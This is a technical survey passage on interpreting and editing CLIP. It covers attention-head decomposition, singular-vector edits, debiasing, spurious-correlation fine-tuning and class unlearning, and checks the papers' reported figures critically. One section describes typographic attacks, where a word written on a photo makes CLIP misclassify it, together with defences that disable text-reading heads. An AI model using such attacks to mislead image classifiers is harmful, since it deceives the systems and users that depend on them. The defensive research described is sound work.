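A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and gives each patch a vector. It adds one extra vector, the class token, which starts the same for every picture and ends up as the image embedding. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. First, attention heads move information between the vectors. Each head takes a weighted average of the vectors and multiplies it by its own matrix. Then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each vector separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

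The final class token is therefore its starting value plus everything that the heads and MLPs added to it. CLIP multiplies this token by a matrix $P$ to bring it into the space it shares with text. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term, so the embedding is also a sum:

$$x = P z_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} c_{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_l$$

Here $z_0$ is the class token's starting value, $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the contribution of that layer's MLP. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this sum to study CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. The formula omits a normalisation step, so they compute that step's scale for each image and apply it to every term.

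Each term has as many dimensions as a text embedding, so it has a dot product with any sentence. The score of a class is the sum of its dot products with the terms. In the earlier toy example, the waterbird on land had the embedding (0.5, −0.9), with the bird on the first axis and the background on the second, and its waterbird score was −0.14. Suppose that one head contributed (0.1, −0.7) to this embedding and everything else contributed (0.4, −0.2). Without that head, the waterbird score becomes

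$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times (-0.2) = 0.20$$

and the classifier gets the picture right. It also loses the 0.1 that the head contributed to the bird. As with SpLiCE, no fixed change to the class vectors could reproduce this edit. Here the reason is that two pictures can have the same embedding and still differ in what this head contributed.

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over a set of images. This method, called mean ablation, removes whatever a term contributes to telling images apart. Ablating all the MLPs at once lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Ablating all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, which leaves 64 heads to examine in ViT-L/14. Earlier layers still matter indirectly, because the late heads work on vectors those layers produce.

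### TextSpan: describing what a head does

TextSpan, Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm, searches for sentences that explain how a head's output varies between pictures. It selects sentences by variance, not average match, because a sentence that matches the output equally well for every picture is little help in identifying what the head distinguishes.

Write $c_k$ for the head's output on image $k$ and $r_j$ for the embedding of sentence $j$, projected onto the space that the head's outputs span. The projection makes $r_j$ short if the sentence describes something the head doesn't express. In each round, TextSpan picks the sentence along which the outputs vary most,

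$$j^* = \arg\max_j\ \mathrm{Var}_k\,(c_k \cdot r_j)$$

and then removes that direction from all the outputs and all the sentences:

$$c_k \leftarrow c_k - \frac{c_k \cdot r_{j^*}}{\lVert r_{j^*}\rVert^2}\, r_{j^*}, \qquad r_j \leftarrow r_j - \frac{r_j \cdot r_{j^*}}{\lVert r_{j^*}\rVert^2}\, r_{j^*}$$

If the method picks "a red colour" in the first round, the subtraction stops it from picking "a scarlet colour" in the second for the same reason. The method is greedy, so it may miss a better set of sentences that doesn't include its first pick.

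Gandelsman and colleagues got the 3,498 candidate sentences from ChatGPT by asking for general descriptions of images, then for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. Sixty sentences per head captured most of what the late heads do. When the researchers replaced each late head's output with its projection onto that head's sixty sentences, and every other term with its average, ImageNet accuracy was still 72.77%.

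Some heads have a clear theme. The top descriptions for one head in layer 22 are "A charcoal gray color" and "Sepia-toned photograph", and one head in layer 23 seems to count objects. The top descriptions for another head in layer 22 include "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Tranquil boating on a lake". We would want to remove this sort of head for Waterbirds. But the themes of many heads are less clear. The top five descriptions for a third head in layer 22 include "An image with dogs", "Joyful toddlers" and "Serene waterfront scene".

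### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues chose which heads to remove by hand. They read the descriptions, labelled each head's role, and ablated the direct contributions of all the heads labelled "geolocation" or "image-location". The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the ablation. The last row is a control in which they removed ten random heads in each of five runs and reported the best worst-group accuracy among the runs.

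| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Worst group, random heads removed | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |

With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rises by 25.2 points at almost no cost to the other groups, and overall accuracy rises from 73.1% to 84.2%. The gain is 11.9 points with ViT-B/16 and only 6.1 with ViT-H/14, which still gets most waterbirds on land wrong. (The overall figures given for ViT-B/16, 76.7% before and 83.8% after, can't be right if the group figures are. Weighted by the test counts, those give 71.7% and 77.0%.)

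The random control shows that worst-group accuracy is easy to change. Before the edit, ViT-L/14 correctly classifies 93.1% of waterbirds on water but only 47.7% of landbirds on water, so it labels too many birds on water as waterbirds. Any edit that lowers the waterbird score for all images will help the worst group, even if the edit has nothing to do with backgrounds. One of the five random removals raised worst-group accuracy by ten points. With ViT-B/16, the best random removal achieved more than half of the gain from removing the location heads. The best of five random removals is a demanding baseline, but removing the location heads still beat it with all three backbones.

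The ViT-H/14 results are better evidence that the edit removes more than a general preference for one class. On land, accuracy rises for both kinds of bird, from 96.4% to 98.0% and from 37.2% to 43.3%. Changing the threshold alone can't raise both, so removing the heads must have improved how the model ranks pictures with land backgrounds. On water, the same model gains 16.9 points on landbirds and loses 7.5 on waterbirds, which could be mostly a shift in the threshold.

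### SITH: editing part of a head

Removing a whole head is a coarse edit, as the toy example showed. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) divides each head into smaller parts. Its method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), analyzes the head's weights without running the model on images. TextSpan does need images, and it can only describe variation that they contain.

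A head does two separable things. Its attention weights determine which patches contribute to the class token, and its value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ determines what it takes from them. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$. If $m$ is the weighted average of the patch vectors, the head adds

$$\sum_{i} \sigma_i\,(m \cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

to the class token. Each $u_i$ is a direction that the head responds to, $v_i$ is the direction in which it then changes the token, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the link. In ViT-L/14 there are 64 such pairs per head and 4,096 in the last four layers. Setting $\sigma_i$ to zero deletes one pair. Since the $v_i$ are perpendicular, this amounts to projecting $v_i$ out of that one head's output, while other heads can still add something in the same direction. In the toy example, we could delete the −0.7 and keep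 the 0.1, which would raise the waterbird score to 0.28 instead of 0.20.

To name the directions, SITH then maps each $v_i$ into the space shared with text and, like SpLiCE, subtracts averages to correct for the modality gap. The average image embedding comes from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, although Gentile and colleagues call their method data-free.

Taking the single most similar phrase can give half an answer. A direction for "a red apple" might come out as "red" or as "apple" if the list contains only those. SITH therefore writes each direction as a positive combination of a few phrases, using an algorithm called Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP). At each step, the algorithm has a set $S$ of phrases and a residual $\rho$, the part of the direction that they don't yet explain. It adds the phrase with the highest

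$$\rho \cdot \gamma_i + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \gamma_i \cdot \gamma_j$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the phrase's centred embedding, then recomputes all the weights. The first term favours phrases that explain what is left. The second favours phrases that resemble those already chosen. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary matching pursuit, which reconstructs the directions well but often gives lists of unrelated phrases. Choosing the most similar phrases outright gives tidy lists and poor reconstructions. For Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.3$ and five phrases per direction.

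The phrases come from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph with about 1.35 million entries. One direction in layer 21 gets the phrases "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california". Some lists are less clear, such as the one for a direction labelled "backyard", which includes "balcony bra".

The language model GPT-5-mini rates each of the 4,096 lists from 1 to 5 for how closely it relates to backgrounds or locations, because there are too many for a person to read comfortably. SITH sets the corresponding singular value to zero if a list is rated 3 or higher. However, the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and COMP can describe only one end of it because it uses positive weights. If one end stands for a kind of bird and the other for a kind of background, the rating depends on which end COMP described, but setting the singular value to zero removes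 both.

### How much better is the finer edit?

Gentile and colleagues tested SITH on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unedited | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular values set to zero | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| TextSpan, heads set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| SITH | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The random control deletes as many singular values as SITH does. Averaged over five runs, it makes the model slightly worse, so SITH's gain of 22.7 points must depend on which directions are deleted. This control is easier to beat than TextSpan's, which was the best of five runs. The average also doesn't show whether some of the random edits helped a lot.

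SITH beats TextSpan by 0.9 points overall and by 2.6 in the worst group. If the worst group is still landbirds on water, 2.6 points is about 59 of its 2,255 photographs. The comparison covers only one backbone and one dataset, and one method relies on a language model's ratings while the other relies on people's labels.

The result also depends on how the heads are removed. Gentile and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, to avoid using images, and got 68.0% for TextSpan. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the outputs with their averages and reported 72.9%, which is higher than SITH's 70.6%. Ignoring normalisation, the class scores under the two kinds of removal differ by $w_k \cdot \bar{c}$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average output of the removed heads. This difference is the same for every picture, so the choice only moves the threshold between waterbirds and landbirds. That shift could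 account for the 4.9-point gap between the two TextSpan results, which is larger than the 2.6-point gap between SITH and the lower TextSpan result.

SITH's clear advances are that nobody has to label heads by hand and that the edit stays in the weights. Zeroing a singular value changes the vectors that later layers receive, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues removed only each head's direct contribution to the embedding. Gentile and colleagues also use SITH to suppress unsafe content and to strengthen useful directions for other tasks. The gains on those tasks are at most one percentage point, as on flowers, where accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5%.

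Neither paper tests whether a probe can still distinguish water from land after the edit. Many other components contribute to the embedding, so the results are evidence only of suppression, not removal.

### ResNet models

The decomposition into layers doesn't work for CLIP models with a ResNet backbone. A ResNet also adds each block's output to its input, but then sets all negative values to zero, so the final result is no longer a sum over layers. Only the last stage, attention pooling, can be decomposed this way. It combines the activations of the last convolutional layer using several attention heads.

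Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write the embedding as a sum over pairs, each consisting of one neuron in the last convolutional layer and one head in the pooling stage:

$$x = \sum_{n}\sum_{h} r^{n,h}, \qquad r^{n,h} = \sum_{i} a_i^h\, z_{i,n}\, W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

Here $z_{i,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at location $i$, $a_i^h$ is head $h$'s attention weight on that location, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the neuron's row in the head's value-output matrix. The activation and the attention weight are scalars, so the contribution of a neuron-head pair lies along $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ for every image.

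Their experiments with the RN50x16 backbone confirm this. Replacing each pair's contribution with its component along a single direction left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole neurons, with contributions summed over all heads, reduced accuracy to 66.9%. A small share of the pairs also accounts for most of the accuracy, since keeping the top 20% and replacing the rest with their averages lowered it by only about five points.

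This seems to make the pairs good candidates for erasure, but Bu and Gandelsman use them to outline objects in pictures and to track how a dataset's content changes over time, not to remove a concept. It is therefore untested whether deleting pairs would help on Waterbirds, where several of the text-based edits do badly with a ResNet-50.

The pairs are also hard to name. One neuron responds to butterflies, and together with one of the heads it responds most to pictures of butterfly clothing. Yet the pair's direction is much closer to the text embedding of "butterfly" than to that of "butterfly clothing", and the phrases that best reconstruct it don't mention clothes. Someone searching for "butterfly clothing" to delete it might therefore miss the pair. Bu and Gandelsman found such cases by looking at pictures, with help from ChatGPT. Many pairs also respond to several unrelated things.

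### Disabling the heads that respond to written words

TextSpan and SITH both find heads in ViT-L/14 that respond to letters. For head 11 in layer 23, TextSpan's top descriptions are "A photo with the letter N" and "A photo with the letter J". The pictures that best match SITH's directions for this head often have watermarks containing those letters. These heads help CLIP recognize text, but they also make it vulnerable to typographic attacks. For example, if someone writes "Goose" across a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify it as a goose.

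Written words are easier to study than backgrounds because researchers can add a word to any photograph and know exactly which patches it covers. They therefore don't need a sentence describing the concept to find the components responsible.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) pasted the name of a wrong class onto each picture and trained linear probes on the class token at every layer. In the final layer, a probe could identify the pasted word more than 99% of the time in every model tested, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. Information about the object built up gradually over the layers, but information about the word appeared suddenly in the second half of the network. Attention layers added the word information, while MLPs tended to make it harder for the probes to detect.

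To find the heads involved, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. The score of a head is

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

where $A_t(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch $t$ in picture $x$. Most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average.

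Dyslexify goes through the heads from the highest score down. It adds a head to the removal set if this improves accuracy on pictures with pasted words, and skips it otherwise. It stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten skips in a row. Removing a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero and leaving the patch vectors unchanged. The final set never contained more than 10.1% of the heads. This procedure tests how each head affects the predictions, which can't be determined from TextSpan's descriptions, but it needs labelled images to measure accuracy.

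The method raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with pasted words by up to 22.06 points and lowered accuracy on the original images by less than one point. Across all the attack datasets, some of which are photographs of real handwritten labels, the largest gain was 31 points. Losses on other tasks were also under one point, except that ViT-L lost 1.74 points on aircraft and 1.17 on food. Hufe and colleagues also used the method to protect a medical model that diagnoses skin lesions.

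They also checked the role of these heads by fixing the class token's attention to itself and scaling its attention to the patches to match. The attack worked less often as attention to the patches decreased.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that attention shows where a head gets its information but not what that information is. They train a sparse network on unlabelled images to break each head's output into features, with a separate encoder for each head so that features from different heads don't mix. They then use two scores to find the heads that respond to words.

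The first score takes the images that activate a feature and averages the cosine similarities between their CLIP embeddings. A feature for Siamese cats activates on similar pictures and scores high, while a feature for a particular word activates on pictures that have little else in common and scores low. The second score measures which patches support a feature. If $a_t$ is the attention to patch $t$ and $g_t$ is how well the information from that patch matches the feature, the feature's strength is $b = \sum_t a_t g_t$, and raising the attention to patch $t$ slightly would change it in proportion to

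$$a_t\,(g_t - b)$$

$T_{\text{text}}$ is the average of the positive values over patches with text, and $T_{\text{other}}$ is the average over the other patches. The score is $T_{\text{text}} / (T_{\text{text}} + T_{\text{other}})$, so it is 1 if only the text patches support the feature and 0.5 if both groups support it equally. Computing the score requires adding words to images but doesn't require class labels.

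Liu and colleagues then shift the chosen heads' attention from the patches to the class token. Across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, they report that their method raises accuracy under attack by up to 46.9%, lowers it on ordinary pictures by at most about 1%, and performs better than earlier defences. The largest gain depends on which models and datasets each paper tested, so it is a poor basis for comparing their method with Dyslexify.

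A refinement reduces the loss further, to close to zero on ordinary pictures, by suppressing a head only when it is unusually active. A head counts as unusually active when the length of its contribution to the class token is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average for pictures without text.

Azuma and Matsui's *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) works on the text side instead, learning a token to insert before the class name in the prompt. It leaves CLIP unchanged, so the image embeddings still contain the word written in the image. Azuma and Matsui also collected RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of real typographic attacks across 100 categories, which Hufe and colleagues later used.

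The small losses in these experiments are in recognising objects and don't measure how much worse the model becomes at reading. Worse reading would be the main drawback for a product search that relies on brand names or an app that recognises street signs. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where the danger of manipulation outweighs the value of recognising text. The refinement by Liu and colleagues has the same drawback, because a picture of a street sign is the kind that activates the heads it suppresses.

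## What does retraining with text achieve that editing a frozen model does not?

The edits described so far use a text description to identify a direction, a word or an attention head, then remove it. If the description is slightly wrong, the edit will be too. Retraining adjusts the weights to reduce a loss computed on many examples, so the examples can make up for a poor description. It can also move an embedding to a chosen place, which is hard to do by deletion alone. But it needs data and can damage parts of the model that nobody meant to change.

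### Training against bias

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, trained only two new vectors. They put these in front of a search query such as "a photo of a smart person", where they act like two extra words, and left both of CLIP's encoders frozen. A small second network, the adversary, receives a face's similarity scores with ten such queries and tries to guess the person's gender from them. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's error, training adjusts the two vectors to minimise

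$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}$$

The first term rewards making the adversary fail. The second is CLIP's usual loss on captioned photographs. Without it, the vectors could make the adversary fail by making every query meaningless. The method therefore needs a gender label for every training face and a separate set of captioned photographs without gender labels. Berg and colleagues took the labelled faces from FairFace and the captioned photographs from Flickr30K.

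The table shows both gender skew in the top 1,000 search results and recall at 5, the share of Flickr captions whose correct photograph is among the five best matches. The backbone is ViT-B/16.

| Training | Gender skew | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 85.9% |
| Adversary only | 0.073 | 64.2% |
| Captions only | 0.247 | 90.6% |
| Both | 0.113 | 88.5% |

Training with both the caption and adversarial terms reduces the over-represented gender's share of the results from about 63% to 56%. Recall rises, but only because the training captions come from the same dataset as the test. Adding the adversary lowers recall by about two points compared with training on captions alone. Chuang and colleagues also halved gender skew on a similar backbone using calibrated projection, which needs no labelled faces, so training has no obvious advantage here.

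The benefit also transfers unevenly to other photographs. After training on FairFace, skew on a second face dataset, UTKFace, fell by 37%, but a measure of bias across the whole ranking rose by 17%. Training on gender lowered racial skew by 40%, but that result seems to come from the version trained without captions. That version lost a quarter of its recall, so its results may be more mixed only because it matches queries to faces less well. Only the queries change, so the image embeddings still encode gender.

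Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, retrained the last matrix of each encoder, which projects its output into the shared space. They added several terms to CLIP's loss, all built on the same pattern. For an embedding $a$, let $G$ contain the embeddings from the same group and $\hat{G}$ those from other groups. The loss is the average over the members $p$ of $G$ of

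$$-\log \frac{\exp(a \cdot p/\tau)}{\sum_{p' \in G}\exp(a \cdot p'/\tau) + \sum_{q \in \hat{G}}\exp(a \cdot q/\tau)}$$

The training pulls members of a group together and pushes other groups away. Two loss terms group images and sentences by class. A third groups either images or sentences by the spurious attribute, so sentences can be used to teach the model to distinguish the attributes water and land from the classes waterbird and landbird.

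Both versions need the class of every training image, and only the image version also needs every image's background label. But Yang, Nushi and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on a validation set was highest, so both versions still needed background labels for that set.

The table gives average accuracy, weighted by the training counts, and then worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, both in percent. This ViT-L/14 takes larger input images than the usual version.

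| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 90.8 / 44.9 | 88.5 / 34.0 |
| Ordinary classification loss | 93.5 / 54.4 | 96.8 / 58.1 |
| CLIP's own loss | 81.3 / 77.1 | 97.2 / 89.7 |
| With spurious attribute in sentences | 84.7 / 77.5 | 97.1 / 89.7 |
| With spurious attribute in images | 83.2 / 77.5 | 96.9 / 90.5 |

Yang, Nushi and colleagues emphasise that their method beats ordinary classification training by 23 and 32 points on the worst-performing group. Nearly all of that gain comes from fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss. Stating the spurious attribute in sentences adds 0.4 points with the ResNet and nothing with the transformer.

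The result for ViT-L/14 is still well above what the edits of frozen models achieved, though part of the improvement probably comes from a better threshold. Before training, this model correctly classified 99% of landbirds on land and 90% on water, but only 34% of waterbirds on land and 56% on water, so it was classifying too many birds as landbirds. Unlike a description of the background, labelled images directly reveal such an imbalance.

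The extra terms seem to change which part of the picture the ResNet uses. Yang, Nushi and colleagues compared heat maps of the model's evidence with a box around the bird. Their score is 0.5 when the maps for the right and wrong classes overlap the bird equally. In the worst group, the ResNet scored 0.128 after training with CLIP's own loss, 0.499 with the sentence term and 0.587 with the image term. It had scored 0.479 before this training, so the sentence term mostly keeps the score from falling. Heat maps are only a rough guide to what a model relies on.

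None of this erases the background. Pulling together pictures that share a background may even make it easier for a probe to read.

The same paper offers some help when the spurious attribute is unknown. An object detector lists what appears in each picture, the method ranks the objects by how much accuracy drops when they are absent, and a person decides which are spurious. This showed that CLIP's ResNet-50 often fails to recognise a baby's pacifier when there is no baby in the picture, with an accuracy of only 30.8%. Fine-tuning raised the lowest accuracy to 96.2%, but ordinary classification training did equally well, and the test had only 50 pictures per class.

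### Forgetting a class by name

In unlearning, the examples that the model should lose form the forget set, and those it should keep form the retain set.

Kravets and Namboodiri worked on forgetting whole classes that a user names in a prompt. Their *Zero-Shot Class Unlearning in CLIP with Synthetic Samples* (2024) does without real photographs of the class but still uses images, which it generates. It builds on a technique that makes the image encoder $g$ less sensitive to changes in a picture. In the form that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, implemented, this means adding random noise $\epsilon_i$ to a picture $x$ several times and minimising

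$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert g(x) - g(x+\epsilon_i)\rVert}{\lVert \epsilon_i \rVert}$$

If noise hardly changes the embedding, the embedding can't contain much detail about the picture. A similar penalty applies to the similarity scores between the picture and the class prompts.

Zhang and colleagues describe the method in Kravets and Namboodiri's *Zero-Shot CLIP Class Forgetting via Text-Image Space Adaptation* (2025) as fine-tuning the text encoder with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the large frozen ones. This kind of adaptation could in principle work without images, because the prompt already identifies the text embedding to move. But the image embeddings would stay the same, so someone searching with a picture of a gull would still find other gulls.

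### CLIPErase

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPErase*, retrain both encoders on images and captions. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f} x_i \cdot y_i$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of an image and its caption in the forget set. Minimising their dot product drives them apart. The retain term is the image-to-caption half of CLIP's own loss, applied to the retain set. The consistency term turns each retained image or text embedding into a probability distribution and penalises any difference from the distribution that the original model gives.

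The table shows classification accuracy for CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and Conceptual 12M (CC12M), and recall at 10 for Flickr30K, before and after unlearning. All values are percentages.

| Test | Forgotten content | Retained content |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1 → 0.0 | 72.9 → 91.0 |
| Conceptual 12M | 96.2 → 0.7 | 93.6 → 97.1 |
| Flickr30K, finding images | 66.7 → 10.6 | 60.7 → 50.4 |
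| Flickr30K, finding captions | 68.3 → 8.8 | 59.2 → 46.5 |

(For Conceptual 12M, the paper's text gives slightly different results, 0.3% for forgotten and 94.8% for retained content.)

Forgetting is close to complete for classification, but the 18-point gain on retained CIFAR-100 classes is weak evidence about unlearning. The model trained on those classes for 20 epochs, which would improve its accuracy on them with or without a forget set. A simpler baseline that raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set reached 0.0% accuracy on the forget set and 90.0% on the retain set. The gain also varies between runs, with retained accuracy at 91.4% after forgetting apples but about 78% after forgetting camels, mountains, porcupines or televisions.

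The Flickr30K results show the damage better, because scores on the retained pairs fell by 10 to 13 points. The method also lowered retained accuracy by 14 points on BLIP, another vision-language model, which started at 97.1% and so had little to gain from extra training on CIFAR-100.

Yang, Dai and colleagues removed the terms one at a time. With the forget term alone, accuracy on the forgotten class was still 18.6% and retained accuracy fell to 64.1%. Adding the retain term gave 9.4% and 73.1%, and then adding the consistency term gave 0% and 90.8%. The last gain in retained accuracy is odd, because a penalty for departing from the original model, whose retained accuracy was 72.9%, shouldn't by itself raise that accuracy by nearly 18 points.

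Stable Diffusion was given the retrained text encoder to test whether it would still draw the forgotten objects. An object detector checked pictures generated from 50 captions per object. It found apples in 100% of the pictures before unlearning and 2% after. Detection fell from 90% to 8% for bicycles, from 84% to 6% for chairs and from 88% to 6% for elephants.

Example pictures suggest that the generator still draws the other things in a caption, such as the woman in "A woman holding an apple". In one example, it stopped drawing the fruit but still drew Apple's products, a distinction that would be hard to make by subtracting the embedding of the word "apple". But the detector looked only for the forgotten object, so there are no figures for how often the generator left out the rest of the caption. As with *Semantic Surgery*, the edit is easy to bypass, here by restoring the original text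 encoder.

The forget term penalises only the match between a picture and its caption. Pictures of apples can therefore keep similar embeddings and remain easy for a probe to identify, as long as those embeddings are far from that of the word "apple".

### Forgetting marmosets but keeping other monkeys

A class name can be too broad to specify what a model should forget. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to forget Disney's Mickey Mouse but keep versions drawn by the public. In their main experiment, CLIP has to forget marmosets and keep three other kinds of monkey, although every training picture has only the label "monkey". That label doesn't distinguish marmosets from the other monkeys, so the user has to show the difference with pictures.

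The method has three stages. The forgetting stage first looks for layers that matter more to marmosets than to other monkeys. If $s$ is the similarity between a picture and the word "monkey" and $\theta^l$ are the weights of layer $l$, the layer's score is

$$\mathcal{I}^l = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert \nabla_{\theta^l}\, s \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert \nabla_{\theta^l}\, s \rVert^2}$$

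A high score means that changing the layer affects the similarity between marmoset images and the word "monkey" more than it does for images of other monkeys. The method then fine-tunes the highest-scoring layers of the image encoder with LoRA to make marmoset images less similar to the word.

This tends to damage the other monkeys too, so the reminding stage trains on them again. It first adjusts the pictures slightly to resemble CLIP's original training data, which isn't available. The ResNet backbones store the average and variance of the features they saw during training, and the adjustment brings the new pictures' features close to those values. CLIP's vision transformers don't store these values, so this step wouldn't work for them without changes. A running average of the weights also keeps the model near its starting point.

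The restoring stage blends the weights of the retrained and original models. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after all three stages. ObjectNet is a dataset of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Forgotten subgroup | Subgroup | Its relatives | All of ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmoset, ResNet-50 | 51.0 → 0.0 | 54.7 → 50.2 | 59.8 → 54.5 | 68.9 → 45.2 |
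| Marmoset, ResNet-101 | 66.2 → 0.0 | 52.6 → 47.7 | 62.3 → 58.5 | 69.2 → 45.9 |
| Box turtle, ResNet-50 | 64.5 → 0.0 | 70.3 → 69.4 | 59.8 → 50.6 | 68.9 → 43.1 |
| Box turtle, ResNet-101 | 66.2 → 0.0 | 77.1 → 80.1 | 62.3 → 59.3 | 69.2 → 46.2 |

The method separates closely related concepts well, whereas plain training to raise the error on marmosets reduced accuracy on the other monkeys to below 1%. However, forgetting one kind of monkey or turtle reduces accuracy on ObjectNet, an unrelated dataset, by about a third.

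The blend determines how much the model forgets. Zhang and colleagues show this for airplanes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes.

| Share of original weights | Airplanes | Other CIFAR-10 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 42.7 | 22.4 |
| 0.65 | 8.8 | 63.2 | 41.2 |
| 0.7 | 12.8 | 66.7 | 43.5 |
| 0.9 | 68.8 | 78.7 | 60.5 |

The paper's formula assigns the share to the retrained model, but the results make sense only if it refers to the original model. No setting makes the model forget airplanes while keeping ImageNet accuracy near its original 62.3%. The paper's stated rule is to choose the blend that maximises accuracy on a set of ordinary pictures, which by itself favours the original model.

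At a share of 0.65, the model still recognises 45.7% of the airplanes in ImageNet, down from 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because they targeted only the CIFAR-10 pictures, but it would be a failure for someone who wants the model to forget airplanes.

They also made CLIP forget cars drawn as sketches. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 68.1% to 2.1%, but its accuracy on cars in two other drawn styles also fell, from 82.5% to 66.0%.

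### ICED: training the encoder to leave a word out

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, combine retraining with the word lists of SpLiCE. ChatGPT looks at the pictures in the forget set and names what they show, which produces a vocabulary suited to the task. About 500 entries are enough. The method then decomposes each picture's embedding into these words, as SpLiCE does, and deletes the target word and its synonyms. Call the rebuilt embedding $\tilde{z}$. One term of the training loss is

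$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert g(x) - \tilde{z} \rVert^2$$

which trains the image encoder to produce the edited embedding directly. For a picture of an airplane above clouds, the encoder should output roughly what "clouds" and the other remaining words add up to. Nobody then needs to decompose pictures or delete words when using the model.

A second term separates the rebuilt embedding from the part of the picture's embedding that the words don't explain, and a third is CLIP's loss on the retain set. With the second term alone, accuracy on airplanes in CIFAR-10 fell to zero, but ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 53.8% to 41.8%. Adding CLIP's loss restored accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 classes but didn't improve it on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy recovered, to 52.0%, only when Lin and colleagues added the word-based term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}}$, which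 therefore protects knowledge that the retained pictures don't cover.

They also prove a bound on the side effects of the deletion. If the weights of the deleted words add up to $W$, and a query for something else has a cosine similarity of at most $\eta$ with each of those words, then the query's score changes by at most $\eta W$. This guarantees a small change only when the words are well separated. In the earlier example, "bamboo" and "forest" had a similarity of 0.6, so deleting "bamboo" could also remove much of "forest". The bound applies to the exact deletion, which the retrained encoder only approximates.

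The table gives accuracy in percent on the forgotten class, the retained related classes and all of ImageNet. All the numbers are from Lin and colleagues, who ran the earlier methods themselves.

| Method | Airplane, ResNet-50 | Airplane, ResNet-101 | Box turtle, ResNet-50 | Box turtle, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.1 / 66.6 / 53.8 | 70.6 / 75.4 / 55.3 | 68.0 / 48.7 / 51.9 | 80.0 / 54.7 / 54.3 |
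| Kravets and Namboodiri | 67.8 / 68.4 / 53.9 | 3.6 / 75.7 / 55.3 | 37.0 / 52.8 / 53.8 | 2.0 / 50.8 / 51.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5.0 / 61.6 / 45.1 | 9.0 / 74.0 / 36.5 | 0.0 / 44.7 / 47.3 | 0.0 / 50.2 / 49.5 |
| ICED | 1.2 / 74.6 / 52.0 | 0.0 / 82.8 / 53.1 | 1.2 / 50.7 / 50.4 | 2.0 / 53.7 / 53.4 |

ICED erases almost everything it should and lowers ImageNet accuracy by at most about two points. Kravets and Namboodiri's method does nearly as well with ResNet-101 but fails with ResNet-50, where it makes CLIP better at recognising airplanes.

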